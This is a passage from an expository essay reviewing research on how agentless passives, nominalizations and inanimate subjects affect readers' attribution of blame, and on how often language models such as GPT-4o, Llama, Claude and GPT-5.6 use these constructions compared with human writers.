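In *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995) had 54 college students read mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder, written in the active or passive voice. After each report, the students rated how badly the victim had been harmed and how responsible the perpetrator was. When reports of violence against women were in the passive, men rated the victim as less harmed and the perpetrator as less responsible. Women's ratings didn't show this, but both men and women expressed more acceptance of violence against women after reading passives.

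Writers on the subject still cite this study regularly, but it deserves some caution because it had only fifty-four participants, and fewer of each sex. I would want a replication before relying on the difference between men and women.

Bohner (2001) is often cited alongside it but studied people as writers. He had 67 students describe a video, on the theory that people who think a woman partly responsible for a rape may reveal this in small features of their language, including passives, without saying it outright. This helps explain why someone writes an agentless passive, but not how the passive affects a reader who had no such belief. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, also leaves the effect on readers unclear. They examined over 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.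 Posters' use of the passive about themselves differed according to the verdict they received, but the passive may not have influenced the verdict, since people who had behaved differently may also have written differently.

Two Italian projects surveyed readers. Meluzzi and colleagues (2021) wrote a news report of gender-based violence and varied only the construction that described the violence. They asked 274 people to speculate about the perpetrator and the victim, and found that passive and nominal wording could reduce the responsibility readers attributed to the perpetrator.

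*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses ratings published the year before, in which 240 people judged 400 real sentences from Italian news about femicides. They rated the sentences on questions such as how far each one "blames the murderer" and presents the event as "caused by a human". The answers were systematic enough that a program could predict about 60 percent of the variation in the blame ratings from the wording of the sentences.

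Real sentences differ in more than grammar. "Husband kills wife" and "Her love for him became fatal" give the reader different facts, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of leaving out the agent. A reader who says that a sentence hardly blames the murderer may still blame him entirely, and be annoyed with the newspaper.

### Police killings on American television

Moreno-Medina and colleagues studied how often the news uses wording that makes causation less clear, and how it affects readers. They count passives that name the agent, passives that don't, nominalizations and intransitives, all of which they rank below the active clause for causal clarity. A single sentence can contain several of these forms.

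The researchers searched the captions of American television news from 2013 to 2019 and found roughly 467,000 sentences about 5,759 police killings and 7,943 killings by civilians. The civilian killings provide the baseline that Stubbs had found missing from critical analysis. For these, the researchers kept only stories that named a suspect, because journalists might otherwise have left out the killer simply because they didn't know who it was.

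At least one of the four forms appeared in 36 percent of sentences about police killings and 29 percent of those about civilian killings. Adjusted for the station and the victim's age, sex and race, the gap was 7.4 percentage points. In the first sentence of a story, which viewers are most likely to notice, it was 12 points. The gap remained when the researchers gave every victim equal weight, so a few notorious cases don't explain it. Newspapers showed a similar pattern, except that they used nominalizations more for civilian killings.

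These figures include passives that mention the officer. Sentences with no explicit agent account for 3.4 of the 7.4 points, so slightly more than half of the gap must come from sentences like "a man was killed by a police officer". This matters because the researchers' experiment suggests that such sentences have little effect on blame.

The gap was about twice as large when the police had killed someone who was reportedly unarmed. It was also larger when an officer's body camera had recorded the killing. The public might judge the police most harshly in these cases, but the researchers found no sign that conservative owners or audiences were responsible for the gap. They also checked the statements of six police departments and found that the wording of a department's statement predicted the broadcaster's wording. Journalists may just be repeating what the police sent them.

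### One killing in four wordings

For the experiment, 2,402 American adults read a five-sentence story online about a real police killing, with the names left out. The researchers varied how the story described the killing and whether it said that the man "was reportedly armed". Then they asked the readers whether the officer was morally responsible and whether he should face penalties from his department or the law.

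People who read a version with no explicit agent were 9 percentage points (13 percent) less likely to hold the officer morally responsible than people who read the active version. Their support was also 7 percent lower for departmental penalties and 8 percent lower for legal penalties. Telling people that the victim was reportedly armed also reduced the share who held the officer responsible by 9 percentage points, but it reduced support for penalties much more than omitting the agent did.

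The passive that named the officer ("was killed by a police officer") made no significant difference to any of the three answers. This is the clearest evidence I know of that teachers and editors are wrong to object to the passive itself.

At the end, the participants retold the story in their own words. Research assistants checked half of these retellings for a statement that a police officer had shot or killed the man. The assistants didn't know which version each participant had read.

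| Opening sentence | Said that an officer shot or killed him | Used the active voice | Described the killing without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer killed a 52-year-old man | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting | 76% | 38% | 29% |

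(The last two columns can overlap with the first, because a retelling may mention the killing more than once.)

The sentence in the third row doesn't include who killed the man, yet 90 percent of its readers said that an officer did, almost as many as when the sentence included that fact. The researchers therefore think that the "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" version affected people's judgments by changing how they responded to the facts, not by keeping the facts from them.

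If so, the effect is real but the usual explanation for it is wrong. According to that explanation, readers blame the agent less because they fail to work out who it was. Here most readers worked it out, and the wording still seems to have softened their judgment, much as it did for Mrs. Smith. Only "died" left a substantial number of people without that basic fact, and in that case the usual explanation may be partly right.

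Some wording may make readers lenient, even when they know who acted, by making the event feel further away. In five studies with participants from four English-speaking countries, Chan and Maglio (2020) found in *The Voice of Cognition* that readers of passives felt more distant in time and space from the activities described and thought about them more abstractly. That could make a killing seem less vivid. But if distance were the whole explanation, "was killed by a police officer" would also have reduced blame, and it didn't do so reliably.

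The table also shows that readers pick up the wording they are given. People who read that a man "died" were about half as likely to use the active voice several minutes later as people who read that an officer killed him. If that happens outside experiments, a sentence in a police statement could influence how people describe a killing to others who never saw the statement.

Some weaker evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared television coverage with answers to a national election survey, and found that respondents supported police funding more when local news had just used more wording of this kind to cover a killing. Coverage broadcast after people had answered showed no such relationship, which makes coincidence less likely. But nobody knows whether the respondents had watched the news.

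### When the rest of the story matters more

Some readers who learn that the man was armed will decide that the officer was justified, however the story is worded. The researchers therefore predicted that wording would matter less in that version, and the estimated effects were smaller. When the man was armed, the four forms taken together no longer had a significant effect on the main judgments, although leaving out the agent still had some. The difference between the armed and unarmed versions wasn't itself statistically significant, so the pattern is plausible but unconfirmed.

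A report about the care home might work the same way. If it said the local council had halved the home's budget, many readers would forgive Marsh even if the next sentence began "Helen Marsh cut". If it said she had ignored two warnings from the night nurse, they would probably blame her however it described the cut, as long as they knew she had made it.

Other context makes less difference than one might expect. The wording still affected how much readers thought Mrs. Smith should pay when they were told a panel's verdict on her, and the wording about Timberlake affected even people who already knew about the incident or watched the video. Verschueren was right that informed readers can supply an agent from memory, but the wording can still affect them.

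These blame experiments never really tested suppression. The police study deliberately avoided it by putting "officer-involved shooting" in the versions without an agent, because readers told only that "a person was killed" couldn't have known that the police were involved. The effects it found therefore come from readers who had been given a strong hint. A stranger who reads a report that never mentions Marsh or her job obviously won't blame Marsh in particular, but we don't know whether they would blame the home, the carers on duty that night, or no one.

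### Much less is known about nouns

Nominalizations are the forms that language models overuse and that researchers have tested least. The police experiment doesn't test them separately. "Was killed in an officer-involved shooting" removes the "by" phrase and adds a nominalization at the same time, and the version with "died" contains the same nominalization. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that nominalizations influenced all their measures of how people saw the killing, but their design can't show this. Readers might have responded the same way to "was killed during a police operation".

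Lingle used nominalizations and agentless passives together. Meluzzi and colleagues provide some evidence that nominal wording can lower perceived responsibility, but they used only one constructed story about one kind of crime. Idan and colleagues (2018) compared noun and verb phrasing more directly, in statements about policies in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found that Israelis felt less angry when the policy was phrased as a noun. But anger at a policy is different from blaming a particular person for harm, so a nominalization might calm people without making them any less sure who was at fault.

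We don't have good evidence on whether readers of a nominalization infer that someone performed the action, as they do for "the ship was sunk". My guess is that they do for "the reduction of the night staff" but often don't for "the reduction in night staffing", which they can read as a statistic.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether a draft full of nominalizations makes readers blame people less. They could give people the same account of the resident's fall with "Marsh cut the night staff", "the night staff was cut" or "the reduction in night staffing", name Marsh elsewhere in half of the copies, and ask who was responsible. Until someone does this, we can't assume that nominalizations reduce blame just because agentless accounts of a shooting do.

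## How often models use nominalizations and agentless passives

Researchers measure how far language models differ from people in their use of nominalizations and passives by running a program on thousands of texts, some by people and some by models. The program labels the grammar of each text and calculates the rate of each construction per thousand words.

Most of these researchers count Biber features, the roughly 67 grammatical and lexical features that the linguist Douglas Biber used in 1988 to compare registers. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as news, conversation or academic writing. The features include past-tense verbs, contractions and first-person pronouns, and separately list nominalizations, agentless passives and passives with "by".

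### One opening and seven continuations

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, took roughly the first thousand words of each, and split each excerpt in half at the end of a sentence. Six models received the first half and wrote about 500 words more, which were compared with the author's own second half. Using the same openings keeps differences between genres from skewing the comparison. Academic articles contain far more nominalizations than podcasts, for example, so comparing a model's essays with people's blog posts would mostly measure the difference between essays and blogs.

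The texts came in equal numbers from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which are available only in instruction-tuned form. The study also used Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), each in a base version and an instruction-tuned "Instruct" version. The researchers told the tuned models to match the style, tone and diction of the opening. They gave the base models the opening without instructions.

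The researchers kept a text only if all six models produced a usable continuation, which left 8,290 texts. *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025), a guide to the data, explains that models sometimes refused to continue a text, for instance because it was violent or sexually explicit. The remaining texts therefore probably include fewer accounts of people hurting one another, where a missing agent matters most.

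The appendix to the 2024 preprint gives the rates. In the table below, the human column shows occurrences per thousand words, and each model's column shows its rate as a percentage of the human rate.

| Construction | Human | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o | Llama 8B Instruct | Llama 70B Instruct | Llama 8B base | Llama 70B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 209% | 214% | 145% | 151% | 88% | 91% |
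| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 51% | 53% | 96% | 89% | 101% | 98% |
| Passives with "by" | 0.9 | 56% | 63% | 118% | 107% | 113% | 103% |
| Past participle after a noun | 1.5 | 257% | 235% | 75% | 75% | 129% | 131% |
| Past participle clause | 0.3 | 273% | 307% | 158% | 150% | 59% | 71% |

In 500 words, a person used about seven nominalizations and four agentless passives, while GPT-4o used about sixteen nominalizations and two agentless passives. The human rates per 1,000 words barely changed between the first half of a text and the second (14.6 nominalizations in both, and 7.7 agentless passives against 7.8), so not all texts gain nominalizations and lose agentless passives as they go on.

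The Llama base models used both constructions at fairly close to human rates. The tuned versions used about 65 percent more nominalizations than the base versions, but only slightly fewer agentless passives. Instruction tuning therefore seems to raise the rate of nominalizations, although the tuned models also had a different prompt, which may account for a little of the change. It's harder to attribute GPT-4o's low rate of passives to tuning in general, because the tuned Llama models don't share it and the researchers had no untuned version of GPT-4o to compare.

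The results show that these tuned models overuse nominalizations, but not that they overuse agentless passives. The best-known figure for agentless passives, GPT-4o's, is below the human rate, and Llama's is about equal to it. These figures therefore don't support the complaint that language models hide responsibility by writing in the passive more than people do.

Per thousand words, GPT-4o used nearly four fewer agentless passives than people did and nearly seventeen more nominalizations. Even if GPT-4o had turned every missing passive into a nominalization, that would explain less than a quarter of the extra nominalizations.

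GPT-4o used fewer agentless passives than the human writers, but it also used fewer passives with "by". About nine in ten of its passives had no agent, almost the same proportion as in the human texts, so the low rate does not mean that it names agents more readily.

### Passives without "be"

GPT-4o's rate also depends on what the program counts as an agentless passive. Reinhart and colleagues give the example "The model was fitted", which has a form of "be". The program puts past participles without "be" in other categories, including one for participles that follow a noun, as in "the solution produced by this process", and one for separate participle clauses, as in "Built in a single week, the house would stand for fifty years".

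These shorter forms can leave out an agent just as easily. A report on the care home could put a participle after a noun, as in "the carers removed from the night shift", without saying who removed them, or begin a sentence with a participle clause such as "Left unattended for six hours". GPT-4o used participles after nouns at more than twice the human rate and participle clauses at about three times that rate.

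The last four rows of the table add up to about 10.5 forms per thousand words for people and about 9.1 for GPT-4o, which puts GPT-4o only about an eighth below the human rate. These sums are rough because the published rates are rounded. We also can't calculate how many of the forms were agentless, because the participle counts include phrases that name an agent. Still, GPT-4o's use of the passive may not have been as low as the headline figure suggests. It seems to have relied more on shorter passives that don't need a clause of their own.

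The figure of about half is still correct for full agentless passives, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o leaves out agents.

### Conflicting claims about the passive

Some reviews of this research report the opposite result for passives. Colando and colleagues, including Reinhart, cite his earlier study as evidence that models use "more passive voice" than people. The closest the preprint's table comes to supporting this is that the Llama models used slightly more passives with "by", which name the agent. *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, a study of medical and financial advice from ChatGPT, also says in its literature review that earlier work found more passives in AI-generated text. That isn't true of GPT-4o's full passives in the texts that Reinhart and colleagues used, though it could be true of another model or kind of writing.

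An observation by the linguist Karolina Rudnicka is closer to their result. She told the Reuters Institute, in *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, that ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly avoid the passive when people ask them to review drafts. The article gives no rates, and a model that removes passives when correcting someone else's draft might still use them when continuing a text.

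### Seven open models in five registers

GPT-4o and Llama 3, both released in 2024, are now old. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven downloadable instruction-tuned models, most of them newer: two Qwen 3 models, two Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Apertus.

Nieth and colleagues also changed the task from continuing a text to writing one from a description. For news, for example, they told the model that it was writing for a British newspaper and gave it a short summary of the story. A model that has just read 500 words of someone's prose can carry on in the same style, so a continuation test may make it look better at matching a register than it is. Working from a description is also closer to how a manager would ask for a report on the resident's fall.

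The researchers compared the results with human conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. They used 600 texts for each register, each cut to about 400 words. The human texts all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no one could have used it to write them.

In every register, all seven models tended to use more nominalizations than people, except for the two Qwen models in the short stories. The overuse is therefore not limited to formal writing or to continuing a text. It even appeared in invented conversations, where a speaker would probably say "they cut the night staff" rather than "the reduction in night staffing".

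There is much less evidence on passives. Nieth and colleagues list several other features that all or nearly all the models used more than people did, including longer words and adjectives before nouns, but they don't list agentless passives. The omission suggests that the models didn't all differ from people in the same direction in their use of agentless passives, though the researchers may have chosen to discuss other features.

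They also measured how far each model's writing was from human writing on all 67 features at once, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity between texts within the human sample, plus the average similarity within the model's sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples. In theory, the result is zero only if both kinds of writing have the same distribution of features, including how features occur together.

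Random samples of human writing of this size also differ slightly from one another, by up to about 0.0025. Every model differed from human writing by more than this in every register, and the gap was especially large in conversation. The Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Larger models weren't consistently better, and showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

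These scores don't show which features made a model unlike people. A model could use agentless passives at an ordinary rate and still score badly because it uses too many adjectives. But the order of the models changes, so GPT-4o's average rate of passives across Reinhart and colleagues' six kinds of writing may not apply to another model writing an incident report.

### Sixteen models in English and Czech

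Biber grouped linguistic features that tend to occur in the same texts into six "dimensions". One dimension runs from "abstract" to "non-abstract" information and includes agentless passives, passives with "by", past participle clauses, participles after nouns, and linking words such as "consequently". Nominalizations belong to a different dimension, which runs from "explicit" reference to reference that depends on the situation. Texts at the explicit end have many nominalizations and relative clauses, and relatively few adverbs of time and place.

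Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) scored 16 models on these dimensions in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave each model the first 500 words of British texts of many kinds and compared its continuation with the original. To judge the size of a difference, they divided it by a measure of how much scores varied between the two halves of the human texts.

Most of the models produced less "abstract" texts than the human authors did, and all of them moved toward explicit reference, many by a large amount. We would expect both results if the models used fewer passives and more nominalizations. But the results are only indirect support for this, because each score combines several features and Milička and colleagues don't give separate rates. For example, a text could also become less "abstract" because it contained fewer words like "consequently".

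The name of Biber's "abstract" dimension is confusing here because people who complain that AI-generated prose is too abstract often mean its nouns. The dimension gives a lot of weight to passives but doesn't count nominalizations, so a model can score as less abstract than a person while using twice as many words like "utilization".

Two base models, davinci-002 and Llama 3.1, were among the closest to human style in English, which agrees with what Reinhart and colleagues found for Llama 3. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote more like newer OpenAI models than like itself with a short prompt. A published rate for a model is therefore a rate for that model with a particular prompt. Changing how randomly the models chose their words had no consistent effect.

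The models were further from human writing in Czech than in English. But the Czech analysis uses eight different dimensions, which Cvrček and others had derived from 137 features of Czech, and the results don't show how often the models used nominalizations or passives. Almost everything we know about these two constructions in model prose comes from English.

### Essays and student reports

Earlier studies compared language models with students. Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura (2024) found more nominalizations in essays by GPT-3.5 Turbo than in essays by learners of English on the same topic. Goulart and colleagues (2024) used Biber features to compare GPT-3.5 with undergraduates, and found that the model's writing was denser in information and less personal. These results fit the later ones, but they don't show that the models differ from skilled writers. Learners may avoid nominalizations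 because they find them difficult.

A more recent study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), found that essays from language models had 14 percent more nouns than essays by people, and half as many pronouns. The count included nouns of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many were nominalizations. The drop in pronouns may still be relevant to agent deletion, since writers often refer to agents as "we" or "they".

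Mak and Walasek (2025) studied 4,820 reports written by psychology undergraduates in Britain between 2016 and 2025. They found that students used more nominalizations after ChatGPT and similar tools became available, while grades stayed about the same.

Colando and colleagues counted both nominalizations and agentless passives in 1,619 data analysis reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, where students could choose from the same four topics every term. Between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, the rate of nominalizations rose by 0.41 standard deviations, and the rate of agentless passives fell by 0.23. GPT-4o also uses more nominalizations and fewer agentless passives than people do.

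The researchers don't know which students used a language model, and some may have picked up the style by reading model prose. But it would be surprising if the models had nothing to do with the change in style. The verb "underscore" appeared 35 times in the later reports and never in the earlier ones.

The same study compared the students with published statisticians and with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The statisticians used more agentless passives than the earlier students or the models did. So the students' writing became less like the statisticians' in this respect, although it became more like theirs overall.

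This is some evidence, though not strong, that the low rate of passives extends beyond GPT-4o. Colando and colleagues combined the texts from all four models, so the three newer ones may differ from GPT-4o. Some of the difference in passives may also come from subject and audience, because the models continued articles from many academic fields while the experts wrote about applied statistics, partly for a general audience.

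No published study seems to give a rate of agentless passives for the leading models of 2026, so we don't know whether those models still use them less than people do.

### What the programs count

The program that Reinhart and colleagues used counts nominalizations by their endings, which Reinhart lists as "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" and "-ity". The last two mostly turn adjectives into nouns, as in "robustness" and "flexibility". These nouns describe qualities, which nobody performs, so a model could use many of them without leaving out an agent.

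Nouns that come from verbs don't always refer to actions either. "Pollution", for example, can mean the chemicals in a river.

Nieth and colleagues print some model-written openings to a story about a Jeep that keeps appearing in someone's rooftop office, and mark the nominalizations. One opening has "absurdity" and "negotiations", neither of which hides who moved the Jeep. Another has "construction", but as part of "the construction crew that must have hauled it up here", which identifies the agent.

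Counting by endings also misses many nouns that do leave out an agent, such as "cut", "death", "attack" and "dismissal". "The night staffing cut led to a death" is counted as having no nominalizations, though it leaves out who made the cut. The program puts these words in a large category of other nouns, such as "table". GPT-4o used nouns in that category at 103 percent of the human rate, but this figure doesn't measure how often it wrote "cut" or "attack".

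These errors may affect people and models differently, which would distort the comparison. Suppose a person writes "the cut in night staffing" and a model writes "the reduction in night staffing". Both leave out Marsh, but only "reduction" is counted as a nominalization. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) found that instruction tuning generally moved models toward words that English took from French and Latin, which include most nouns in "-tion", "-ment" and "-ity". So GPT-4o's doubled rate may partly reflect its use of longer words, and may overstate how much more often it turns actions into nouns.

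The Biber features don't cover some wordings that leave out agents. "Night staffing fell" contains neither a passive nor a nominalization, and the features don't count intransitive verbs used this way. They also don't identify abstract subjects, as in "budget pressures forced the cut". A model could therefore use fewer agentless passives than people do and still leave out more agents.

A more basic problem is that these programs count constructions without checking whether the text names the agent. "Marsh's reduction of the night staff" adds as much to the nominalization count as "the reduction in night staffing". "The night staff was cut" counts as one agentless passive whether the report names Marsh in the sentence before or never mentions her.

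Rates per thousand words also depend on how often a text reports actions. GPT-4o used adjectives before nouns at 150 percent of the human rate and past-tense verbs at 83 percent, so it may have used more words to describe things and fewer to say what happened. If so, it would have had fewer occasions to use a passive. Moreno-Medina and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of television news by measuring what share of sentences about killings used each kind of wording. Researchers could do the same with models by choosing a set of harmful acts and measuring what share of the mentions name the agent.

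Reinhart and colleagues have published their counts for every text, labelled by type, so other researchers could calculate separate rates for news or academic writing, but none of their six categories covers incident reports. An average also can't show which sentences contain the passives. A 500-word report on the resident's fall with two agentless passives would be below the human average, but one of them might be "the night staff was cut", in a report that never mentions Marsh.

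## Abstract and inanimate subjects in place of people

A report on the resident's fall could contain no passives and still never mention Marsh. It might read: "A review of staffing identified the need for savings. The new rota put two carers on the night shift. Budget pressures left no alternative." People identify needs and put carers on shifts, but the subjects of these sentences are a review, a rota and budget pressures.

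Readers of a phrase like "the policy decided" usually assume that the noun stands for someone, because a policy can't literally decide anything. The choice of noun largely determines whether they can work out who that is.

Clark and colleagues mention two ways of understanding such sentences. In metonymy, a speaker refers to one thing by naming another connected with it, such as "the White House" for the president's staff. In personification, the speaker treats a thing as if it were a person. A reader who recognizes a metonymy can trace the noun back to people, but there may be no people behind a personification.

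### Organizations, documents and abstractions

In the sentence "The care home cut the night staff," the home stands for the people who run it, but it is also an organization that can be held responsible for what they do. It employs the carers, and the resident's family can complain to it or sue it. The sentence therefore identifies a responsible party, though it doesn't name Marsh. This can be too vague when people inside the organization did different things. If Marsh made the cut and her deputy objected, "the care home" covers both of them, along with the night carers, who had no say. The noun also has to be specific enough to identify the organization. "Management cut the night staff" is clear enough in a report about a single home, but "the authorities" in a news story could be almost any public body.

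In "The review found that two carers were too few", the subject is a document. A reader who knows which review it was can usually find out who wrote it, but not if the writer never identifies the document, as with the surveys that van Leeuwen noticed in the *Sydney Morning Herald*.

A document used as the subject of a sentence can point readers to the wrong people, even when it is clearly identified. "The review found" is short for "the reviewers found". But "the review cut the night staff" would point to the reviewers, when it was Marsh who read their advice and chose to follow it. "The policy required two carers" might refer to a minimum that the trustees set years ago, which left Marsh free to employ more. It helps to ask whether the writers could have performed the act simply by writing. They can recommend or promise something in a document, but somebody else usually has to cut the staff.

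An abstraction such as "budget pressures" has no members or authors. The sentence doesn't show who set the budget, and Marsh, the trustees and the local council might all have had a part in it. Readers can identify who was responsible only if the writer names them elsewhere. An abstraction is still sometimes the fairest description, as with inflation, which nobody at the home caused.

### Inanimate subjects in 14 models

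The Biber features miss such subjects. The best evidence on how often models use them comes from the first of two experiments that Clark and colleagues published in October 2026. They counted inanimate subjects of active verbs that normally need a person or an animal, such as "swallow". A parser picked out the candidates, and a second program checked each one in its sentence.

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of GPT-5.6, and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: two versions of Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3.

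The researchers collected three kinds of writing. Twelve of the models each held ten casual conversations, on subjects such as learning the guitar or getting a dog, with another model playing the user. The nine larger models also searched five real software projects for bugs and discussed what they had fixed. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, on topics such as phones in school and community service.

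For human writing, the researchers used film and television subtitles to match the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange to match the coding, and 2,934 highly scored essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They found that all nine larger models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs than people did.

The researchers didn't score the subtitles or the StackExchange posts for this feature, so the finding compares the models only with schoolchildren writing set assignments. Adults who write incident reports may use more abstract and inanimate subjects than schoolchildren do, in which case the models would look less unusual beside them.

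### Translating the sentences into Japanese and back

Clark and colleagues also ran a check that needed no human writers. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and then back into English. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording while roughly keeping the meaning. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model probably could have said the same thing without it.

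In all three settings, inanimate subjects with animate verbs largely became rarer for almost all the larger models, so the finding is less likely to apply only to schoolchildren. The Llama models and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo changed least in translation overall, and their use of verbs was closest to the students'. Olmo Think, which reasons before it answers, was more like the larger models.

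But the check can't show that a model left out a person. The researchers explain that "bites" in one of their examples, "Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry bites", stands for "causes an issue". If the translator made that substitution, the example would drop out of the count but still wouldn't mention anyone. The translator also worked on one sentence at a time. It might change "the new rota swallowed two jobs" to "the new rota eliminated two jobs", but it would have no information about Marsh.

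### Stacked nouns and a newer Claude

In conversation, most of the nine models also used more stacked nouns than people did. Clark and colleagues define these as groups of three or more nouns that modify one another, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator". The round trip made stacked nouns rarer in conversations and coding, but in the essays it significantly changed their frequency for only two models.

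A stack of nouns can leave out agents just as a single nominalization can. "The night staffing reduction decision" doesn't identify who decided or who reduced the staffing. A stack can also be the subject of an active verb. In one essay, Kimi K2.5 wrote that "Policy 1's class-time shutdown requirement directly addresses this". The clause leaves out the students who would have to switch off their phones and the teachers who would have to make them.

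Not every new model is worse in these respects. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, and in eight of them the 95 percent intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons cover all the features the researchers linked to difficult reading, so they are only indirect evidence about inanimate subjects. Still, they suggest that a developer can change this kind of style within one model generation, and that any published rate may soon be out of date.

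### What the models' subjects stood for

Clark and colleagues wanted to know why AI-generated text is hard to understand. They chose features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, and didn't test readers themselves. They didn't ask whether readers could tell who was responsible for an action, and most of their examples would give a reader little reason to wonder. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that "sometimes chaos has a 1099" (an American tax form), which doesn't help anyone avoid blame. Examples of other features are about cats and guitars.

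Still, some of the examples do use a thing as the subject where a person belongs. In an essay, Opus 5.5 mentioned the skills "the worksheet hoped to teach", although it was a teacher who hoped to teach them. Kimi K2.5 wrote that "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions", which attributes a mistake to an objection instead of to the people who raise it. Those people are harder to identify than the worksheet's author, because the objection belongs to nobody in particular.

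In the example closest to an incident report, from a coding session, Claude Sonnet 5 described a check in the software that covered one type of data but "forgot its sibling". A programmer forgot it, but the sentence doesn't identify which one, though other programmers could find out from the project's records. The wording may also have been tactful, since the simulated user was playing the software's owner and might have made the mistake.

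None of the inanimate subjects in the researchers' examples of this feature is an organization, so the examples reveal little about sentences like "the care home cut the night staff". The count probably also leaves out "budget pressures forced the cut", because "force" doesn't normally need a living subject, as in "the storm forced the ship into harbour". The researchers thus counted the odder sentences, which a reader is much more likely to notice than "budget pressures forced the cut" in a real report.

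### Fewer passives without more people

The account of the review, the rota and the budget pressures has no passives and doesn't mention Marsh. Reinhart and colleagues found nearly four fewer agentless passives per thousand words in GPT-4o's texts than in people's. Four extra clauses per thousand words like "the new rota put two carers on the night shift", which also leaves out the person responsible, would offset that difference.

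Human writers also use many active sentences with non-human subjects. *Investigating Stylistic Profiles for the Task of Empathy Classification* (2023) examined narrative essays in which students took the role of a doctor. Two thirds of the sentences were active, and 22 percent of those had a non-human subject. Because the essays were stories about patients, one would expect them to have human subjects more often than a report on staffing would.

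In the statistics reports that Colando and colleagues collected, first-person pronouns became rarer along with agentless passives. Their rate fell by 0.28 standard deviations, slightly more than the rate of agentless passives did. If students had been changing "the model was fitted" to "we fitted the model", they would have used more of these pronouns. First-person pronouns also had the largest weight in the statistical model that separated the language models' academic writing from the students' and experts', and a higher rate of them indicated a human author.

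Colando and colleagues print 15 examples of the verb "underscore" from the later student reports. Twelve are active, with subjects such as "this analysis", "this finding" and "the prediction". The other three are passive, with a statistic in the "by" phrase, as in "underscored by an F-test". None of the 15 has a person doing the underscoring. Leaving the person out is harmless in a student's report, because the grader knows whose analysis it was. It would matter more in a care home's report that read "this analysis supports a reduction in night staffing" and didn't identify who did the analysis or who acted on it.

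In *Dense and Disconnected*, Markey, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared a small set of ChatGPT texts in two genres with work by novices and by published academics. The generated texts were denser with information, yet often read as "empty" and "dialogically closed", which roughly means they left little room for anyone else's view. That would fit prose that mentions few people, though a dense text can still name everyone involved.

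The evidence therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't confirm, that models with low passive rates leave out many agents by using non-human subjects. The passive rate comes from GPT-4o continuing existing texts in 2024, and the results on inanimate subjects come from other models doing other tasks two years later. Nobody seems to have counted both in the same texts and checked which agents were missing. The models may also use these subjects mainly where no one did anything important, as with the chaos and its tax form, and name people normally when reporting a decision.

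Counting human subjects wouldn't settle the question either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay appealed to expert opinion more often than people who wrote without one. "Experts recommended the cut" is active and has a human subject, but a reader couldn't tell who the experts were or that Marsh took their advice.

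## Why instruction tuning favours noun-heavy prose

Llama 3's tuned versions used about 65 percent more nominalizations than its base versions, so the later training probably caused most of the increase. That training has several stages, and nobody seems to have traced the increase to any one of them. The people who rate models' answers may prefer dense prose, developers may reward short answers, or the examples that models learn from may already be full of nouns.

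### What raters reward

OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a procedure that many developers have since adapted. People first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce answers that score well.

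Training on raters' choices can increase nominalizations even if raters don't like them as such. Official and academic writing is full of them, so a rater who is in a hurry or doesn't know the subject may take a phrase like "the reduction in night staffing" as a sign of expertise. If raters choose answers with such phrases even slightly more often, training can make the model use them regularly.

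The closest evidence is about single words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts. The words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and published abstracts, so the model probably didn't just copy their frequency from its training data. They also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria passed on their own vocabulary. Juzek and Ward suspect that underpaid raters who are short of time judge an answer by its words because that is quicker than judging its content.

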